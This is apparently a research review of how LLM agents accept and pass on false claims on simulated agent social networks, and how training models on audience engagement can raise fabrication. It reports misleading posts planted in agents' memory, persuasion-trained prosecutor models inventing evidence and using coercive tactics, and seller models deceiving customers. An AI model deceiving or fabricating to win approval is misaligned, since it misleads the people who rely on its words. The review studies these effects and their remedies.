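Yu and colleagues also removed the fabricator after round 4 and let the other agents continue. At round 10, acceptance was within 0.8 percentage points of its round 5 level for both models and at every level of plausibility.

The articles were still on the web, so agents kept finding the evidence that had persuaded them, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have gone on believing the claims from memory. Honest agents' articles made little difference. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 83.1% of claims when only the fabricator could publish and 84.4% when agents that accepted a claim could publish too. In a separate test without interaction, one false article among ten search results led to 88% acceptance. Five or more raised that to at least 98%, so repetition mattered for this model, though the first article had most of the effect.

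The researchers then compared four remedies, also with Qwen3-8B.

| Remedy | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| "Official source" label on the background pages | 83.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% |
| One article refuting the claim, added after round 5 | 57.1% |
| Platform notice to every agent that the claim is false, after round 5 | 27.8% |

The labels probably failed because the official pages contained nothing about the invented claim. The notice worked best, but a platform can send one only if it already knows a claim is false. The experiment also included no true claims, so we can't tell whether agents would have abandoned a true claim just as readily when told to.

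### Social posts in an agent's memory

Zhang and colleagues tested whether misleading posts could influence agents through memory after a conversation had ended. They built a replica of Moltbook and let agents with five different personalities, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, read its posts in the background. Later, the agents answered a related question from their user.

The researchers varied two signs of credibility: whether a moderator or an ordinary member wrote the post, and whether the comments all supported it or included at least one doubt. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed, the misleading advice affected 61% of answers from agents with a bold personality and 17% from sceptical ones, with an average of 47% across the five personalities. Agreement mattered more than the writer's status. Comments that included doubt sharply reduced the effect even of moderators'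 posts, and unanimous support made ordinary members' posts persuasive too.

This is good evidence that apparent agreement can make agents adopt bad advice. However, a comment that expresses doubt also gives the agent a reason to hesitate, so some of the difference may come from the comment's content. The researchers did not vary vote totals, so the result doesn't show how agents respond to them.

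Agents saved none of the advice without a request from the user, 27% of it after a casual hint, and 91% after an explicit request to save useful findings. After an explicit request, the advice misled 76% of agents in a new session, or 42% if they could search the real web. Memory alone can therefore preserve a false claim when an agent no longer sees the original post.

The effect was much weaker when the misleading post was one of twenty. Even after the explicit request, agents saved it in 29% of runs and followed it later in 18% (about eight of 45). These results come from a single model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. The researchers did not test whether agents would adopt accurate advice at the same rate.

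### Passing on a claim without believing it

An agent can pass on false information without accepting it, or because it has no choice. In the 2025 simulation by Maurya and colleagues, GPT-4o agents rewrote news articles in turn, and every agent had to pass on its version. The auditing agent used its ten questions to check each version but did not correct anything.

When all the agents in a chain had the same persona, 31% of the chains reached the researchers' most serious category, "propaganda", compared with 85% when the personas were mixed. Mixed chains probably did worse because each persona emphasised different things, and later agents could not consult the original to restore what earlier ones had left out. On average, about eight out of ten answers were missing or wrong for a technology story, compared with about one for the most resistant education story.

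The label "propaganda" exaggerates what the test measured. A chain got this label if, on average, more than three of the ten answers were missing or wrong, even if its agents had only left out details.

Models that imitate people may also misrepresent why people share things. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models the profiles of people who had answered three surveys on false claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics. The rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was between 0.34 and 0.61 among the people, and between 0.74 and 0.96 among the models imitating them. People sometimes share claims they doubt, for amusement or to express an identity, but the models responded almost as if sharing followed from belief.

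The models also gave heavy weight to attitudes such as trust in science and very little to whom a person talks to, although both helped to predict people's answers. A simulation built on such models could underestimate how far a claim spreads among people who don't believe it. Remedies that work on models may also fail on people. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), reminders about accuracy made models better at sharing true rather than false entertainment news, but had no such effect on the people they imitated.

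Models that are not imitating anyone can also repeat a claim without believing it. When researchers fed generated text back to models in *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), complete false claims appeared more often, but explicit endorsement of them was lower. An agent might write "some reports say" and still expose new readers to the claim, and a ranking based on mentions would count that hedged mention as support.

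### Whether agents favour false claims

The experiments show that agents accept false claims and pass them on, but not that agents generally pass on false claims more than true ones. Yu and colleagues tested only false claims, and Metales and colleagues found that models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. With no other information, the models seem to have responded to the reports regardless of whether they were true.

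True claims can have an advantage over false ones when models have relevant knowledge. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents discuss questions after one or more had read a true or false passage. On a commonsense task, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48–81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25–28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where one of the three models showed no difference.

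False answers spread because the misinformed agents disagreed with the others more often and had more influence when they spoke last. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it adopted the other's answer no more often if that agent was misinformed than if it was uninformed.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether sensational wording made false passages more convincing to a single agent. They used eight styles, including clickbait, rumour and conspiracy theory. Compared with a plain false statement, no style changed the odds of a wrong answer by more than about a third. The test measured only belief, so agents might still be more likely to reply to or repost a sensational passage.

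A network can also end up accepting false claims even if its agents favour true ones. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), the smallest models became more confident in true and false claims alike. Two larger models, Qwen-7B and Gemma-4B, moved less towards false claims than true ones, but 83% of Qwen-7B's simulated groups and 88% of Gemma-4B's still came to accept the false ones. Four other models rejected the false claims.

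Some findings suggest that false information has an advantage in particular circumstances. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes false evidence as "more readily adopted and propagated", but the agent that introduced it also held a key piece of evidence, and the agent's position in the group may explain its influence. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), accurate information spread more when the more capable agents were at the centre of the network, and invented information spread more when they were not. Engagement ranking could produce the second arrangement by making unreliable agents prominent, even if no agent preferred false content.

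*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides the closest evidence about sharing itself. Models rated their willingness to reshare true and false news, and adding an image increased sharing by 14.5% for false items and 5.3% for true ones. These increases do not show that the models shared false news more often than true news overall.

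## Training models on what an audience of models prefers

The agents in these experiments decided what to believe and pass on, but their underlying models stayed the same. A developer can also train a model on the posts that an audience preferred, so that past engagement affects everything the model writes afterwards. Authors would then adapt to what earned reactions, the third condition for a harmful filter, even if no agent ever noticed its own upvotes. (On Moltbook, agents' posts drifted without any training, and it was unclear whether votes had anything to do with it.)

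In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write social media posts, sales pitches and campaign speeches that an audience of models preferred. They report in the abstract that a 7.5% rise in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation.

### How the training worked

El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a news article and asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". The model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different biographies, some from fiction, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each reader chose the post it would like. The readers saw only the two posts, so they could not check either one against the article.

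The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the post that most readers chose and discards the other. The model then trains on the winning post and on the reasoning it wrote before that post. The quantity it learns to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

where $a$ is the article, $m_y$ is the winning post with its reasoning, and $\pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)$ is the probability that the model would write it. Reducing this loss makes the winning posts more likely. Nothing in it depends on accuracy, and a post that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that won by 20 to 0.

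The other method, text feedback, trains the model to predict both the winning post and the comments each reader wrote on the two posts before choosing. El and Zou gave each set of comments the same weight as the winning post, so the loss for each article has 20 terms for readers' comments and one for the post.

After training, the models wrote about 1,024 new articles, and simulated readers compared their posts with those of the untrained versions.

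| Model | Training | Reader choices won against the untrained model | Posts flagged as disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | | 7.78% |
| Llama | Winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% increase in the abstract is the rise in Qwen's flagged posts from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to about 49. Llama also became more popular with readers, but its share of flagged posts fell. Even after training, that share was higher than Qwen's. El and Zou give an average increase of 71% across the four trained models, which is only 0.5 percentage points. The 71% is so high because the same change is a much larger percentage of Qwen's low starting rate.

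GPT-4o flagged a post as "disinformation" if it contained numbers or statistics that were not in the article. This test would miss a false story without numbers and flag a correct figure from another source. In El and Zou's example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, and the trained model's post said 80. This error isn't sensational, so the results provide little evidence about whether the readers rewarded sensational posts.

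### Sales and elections

The changes in the sales pitches were small. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in 0.91% of the untrained Qwen's pitches and at most 1.43% after training, a difference of about five pitches in 1,024. For Llama, the rate rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%. In the campaign speeches, unsupported numbers rose from 5–6% to 6–7%. Populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama.

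The abstract makes the trade-off between success and honesty look more direct than it was in these two tasks. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models that El and Zou trained by different methods. It also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with the method that produced those rises.

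### How much selection can change in one round

Even if readers do prefer false posts, training on the winners of pairs can raise the number of false posts only so far. Suppose that 2% of a model's posts are false, and that a false post beats a true one 60% of the time. If the model writes two posts independently, both are false in 0.04% of pairs and exactly one is false in 3.92%. The false share of the winners is therefore 0.04% plus 60% of 3.92%, or about 2.4%. In general, if $f$ is the false share and $w$ is how often a false post beats a true one, the winners' false share is

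$$f' = f^2 + 2f(1-f)\,w.$$

If false posts always won, 3.96% of winners would be false. The share can never quite double, because a pair of false posts produces only one winner. The same limit applies to any other trait of a post, such as containing a number.

Qwen's rate would rise from 1.66% to 2.0% if posts with unsupported numbers won 60% of their pairs with other posts, and to 3.3% if they won every pair. Both trained versions of Qwen exceeded that upper limit. Win rates alone could explain the fall in Llama's rates, if such posts won between 34% and 42% of their pairs. El and Zou do not report how often these posts won.

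Chance may explain some of Qwen's excess. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained Qwen's rate was 2.70% in the repeat, although it received the same instructions and had no contact with either audience. The average of the two starting rates is about 2.2%, which would put the upper limit at 4.3%, not far below the observed 4.79%. But Qwen would reach that limit only if posts with unsupported numbers won every time, which is unlikely because the readers couldn't tell which numbers the article supported.

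The readers may instead have preferred posts with numbers in general. A model that learns to include more figures has more chances to get one wrong, even if it is as careful as before. Some findings about other audiences make this plausible:

- Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, cite evidence that numerals raised clicks on real news headlines by 5.2%.
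- *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports that language models add more claims and evidence when asked to write for higher engagement. Real users' engagement was more closely linked to emotional expression.
- In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), marketing language that included invented clinical evidence led models to recommend a product over a better-known brand.

A preference for numbers could not by itself have tripled Qwen's rate, because the doubling limit applies to numbers too. Qwen would also have had to use numbers more often than its training examples did, which is possible because fine-tuning may not match the proportions in the examples.

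### The missing control

Fine-tuning itself could also have made Qwen less careful, whatever the readers preferred. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, and did not train a control model on a randomly chosen post from each pair. If the control model's rate had also risen to about 4%, the readers' choices would not be the cause. Training another model on the losing posts would also have been a useful check, because its rate should fall if readers favoured unsupported numbers.

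The repeat with the second audience gives some reason to suspect that the training is the cause. The rates of unsupported numbers in social media posts for that audience are below.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on winning posts | Trained on winning posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

Training only on winning posts lowered the rate in three of the four cases across both audiences. The rate rose with both audiences only for Qwen after text feedback, the method in which most of the loss came from readers' comments. Learning to write those comments might have affected how closely Qwen kept to the article.

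Other harms were also less consistent with the second audience. Disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales and populism rose with both audiences. El and Zou conclude that the general pattern holds but varies in strength with the audience and the kind of harm.

### How reliable the detectors and the readers were

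El and Zou compared each detector's answers with human labels for 20 examples. For social media disinformation, GPT-4o was right about nine of the ten posts that contained unsupported numbers and nine of the ten that did not. Ten acceptable posts are too few to measure an error rate as low as 1%, but because the problem is so rare, even that rate would account for about ten of the 17 posts GPT-4o flagged from the untrained Qwen. GPT-4o's answers also varied between runs. It checked the same posts from the Qwen model trained only on winners three times and flagged 3.2%, 3.7% and 5.0% of them.

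Another problem with the sales detector is that it checked whether a pitch recommended or excused unfair or deceptive practices, not whether the pitch matched the product description. One pitch invented a silicone case for a watch, which is misleading but doesn't recommend deception.

El and Zou tested whether people shared the simulated customers' tastes by showing 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the published p-value suggests.

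This is reasonable evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that people rewarded deception. At the detector's rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained any misrepresentation, so people must have preferred the others for different reasons. El and Zou did no similar check for the social media posts.

Simulated readers do not always predict people's choices well. Jung and An used 2,892 pairs of headlines that the news site Upworthy had tested on its visitors. When they asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would click, its choice matched the headline people clicked more often in 53.7% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's choices in 72.1%. After training on click records, the same small Qwen model reached 86.5%. Before that training, it had favoured headlines phrased as questions,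 which lowered clicks.

This mismatch matters less in agent networks, however. El and Zou point out that if AI assistants do people's shopping, sellers will want to persuade the assistants, so a simulated customer will be close to the real one. The same applies to posts that only agents read. A model trained on these readers' choices would learn their tastes, whether or not people share them.

### Persuading a juror over many rounds

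A later experiment let the effects of selection build up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly tries out answers and shifts towards those that earn more reward. It trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors. The cases came from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and each had a fixed list of evidence. After each of the prosecutor's three speeches, a larger Qwen model playing a juror gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

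Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised a juror's chance of convicting by 49 percentage points from a starting chance of 10%. After 100 training steps, it raised that chance by 86 points from the same start. Over the same period, invented pieces of evidence increased from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more facts in two settings outside their training, selling houses and giving advice on nutrition.

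A sixfold increase is arithmetically possible with 100 rounds of selection instead of one. Wei and colleagues also measured whether the audience rewarded falsehood, which El and Zou did not. They compared 8,800 trials, controlling for the strength of each case, the prompt and the prosecutor model. Misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the tactics most closely associated with jurors being more willing to convict. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were too, so a prosecutor could have improved without lying. The comparison shows only a correlation, but together with the increase during training, it makes a much stronger case that selection caused the fabrication.

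The prosecutors may sometimes have mistaken false claims for true ones rather than lying. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true according to the evidence, and more heavily trained versions accepted more of them. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at this task, but they still used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.

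Penalising those tactics worked better. Another copy of the juror model checked the speeches, and the prosecutor lost reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic the checker found. After 200 steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer such tactics, but they also gained much less persuasive power. The model had rewarded invented evidence as a juror, but it could identify much of that evidence when asked to look for it. A platform whose agents engage with false posts might therefore be able to use the same model to review those posts.

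The pressure to persuade does not affect every model equally. *Toolflation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models acting as sellers had an incentive to lie but were not told to. Some deceived their customers, while others almost never did.

### Learning from Reddit's votes

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used votes from people instead of simulated readers. Scott and Roberts collected about 400,000 Reddit comments and labelled each a success if it scored at least 40% as high as the comment it answered. They trained a small Llama model to predict these labels, which it did correctly about 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

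Scott and Roberts trained one version of each model on ordinary chat conversations and another on Reddit conversations. After training on ordinary chats, all six models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. After training on Reddit conversations, three scored lower and three scored higher. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Because TruthfulQA scores fell even when the training included no Reddit text, Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy.

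This tests selection by engagement more closely than training directly on posts does, but it also lacks a control. Training with a reward for something unrelated, such as shorter answers, would show whether any reward lowers the score. The truthfulness test may be unreliable here too. Before training, the 70-million-parameter model scored better than the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests the score was measuring something besides truthfulness.

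### Training on Moltbook posts

*The Moltbook Files* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days, at three intensities. It also did the same with an equal number of Reddit posts, the kind of control that El and Zou's study lacked. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions that the models answered correctly.

| Intensity of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
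|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Training on text from agents lowered the model's truthfulness from 36.6% to 18.7%, but training on Reddit posts caused most of the same fall, and at low intensity it did slightly more damage. The researchers conclude that the loss comes from training on social media in general rather than from agents' text in particular. Even this may be too specific, because they did not test other informal text, such as personal letters or transcripts of conversations.

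The researchers also asked another model to rate the trained models' answers for signs of harmful intentions, with higher ratings being better. The average rating out of 100 fell from 93 to 80 after medium training on Moltbook posts and to 75 after medium training on Reddit posts. After high-intensity training on Moltbook, it was about 93 again. If Moltbook's content were the cause, more training on it should have lowered the rating further, so this is weak evidence of any lasting effect.

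The training set gave no extra weight to posts with more upvotes, so the experiment did not test selection by engagement. The set still contained many of the site's cryptocurrency strings, because the spam filter removed only 46 of nearly 2.7 million pieces of text. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can halve a truthfulness score without any audience choosing the examples. Some of the change that El and Zou attribute to competition could therefore have come from the fine-tuning.

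### Retraining on winners again and again

If a developer trains each new model on the most popular outputs of the last one, even a weak preference can eventually determine what the models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process mathematically, with image generators as the motivating example. Some image generators show a user four pictures to choose from, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets for training later models.

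In their theory, a model produces $K$ outputs, and the chance that a user picks output $x_k$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$, the reward, expresses how much the user likes an output. The next model learns to produce outputs in the proportions in which users picked them. From one model to the next, any output's share grows by a factor of less than $K$. For pairs this factor is 2, the same limit as in the example of the false posts.

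Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises with every round, by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that any output can earn and the variance measures how much the outputs still differ. Progress is therefore fastest when some outputs are much more popular than others. It stops when all of them are equally popular, and by then the model produces only the outputs that users liked most. The variety it started with has gone.

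Adding material that nobody has selected slows this down. In the table, 2% of posts are false at the start, and false posts win 60% of their pairings with true ones. The unselected posts come from a source that always contains 2% false posts. The figures in each column follow from Ferbach and colleagues' equations.

| Rounds of training | False posts, winners only | False posts, one tenth unselected | False posts, half unselected |
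|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 11% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 46% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 87% | 26% | 2.5% |

The false share settles at about 2.5% when half of the posts are unselected, but rises to about 47% when only a tenth are. This is because a 60% preference multiplies a small false share by about 1.2 in each round. If winners make up less than five sixths of the training set, the unselected posts dilute the false share by more than the preference increases it.

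In theory, training on winners alone can reduce falsehood as well as increase it. If true posts won 60% of the time, the false share would fall from 2% to about 0.2% in ten rounds. The theory also assumes that every model reproduces its training data exactly and that preferences never change. Qwen's results cast doubt on the first assumption, since its rate of unsupported numbers rose more than the selection of winners seems able to explain.

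Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens when someone tampers with the choices, as owners did with votes on early Moltbook. In its experiments with small images, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from this tampering.

Audiences with different tastes may prevent the loss of variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that if several different reward functions select the outputs a model trains on, the model can, under certain conditions, settle on a mixture that serves all of them. This would be harder on a platform whose agents are mostly copies of one model.

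The audience may also change along with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses users whose tastes shift as they see the model's outputs. If the model is trained only on outputs users selected, any item could end up as the only one it produces, with users' preferences matching that item completely. It need not be the item users would have chosen at the beginning.
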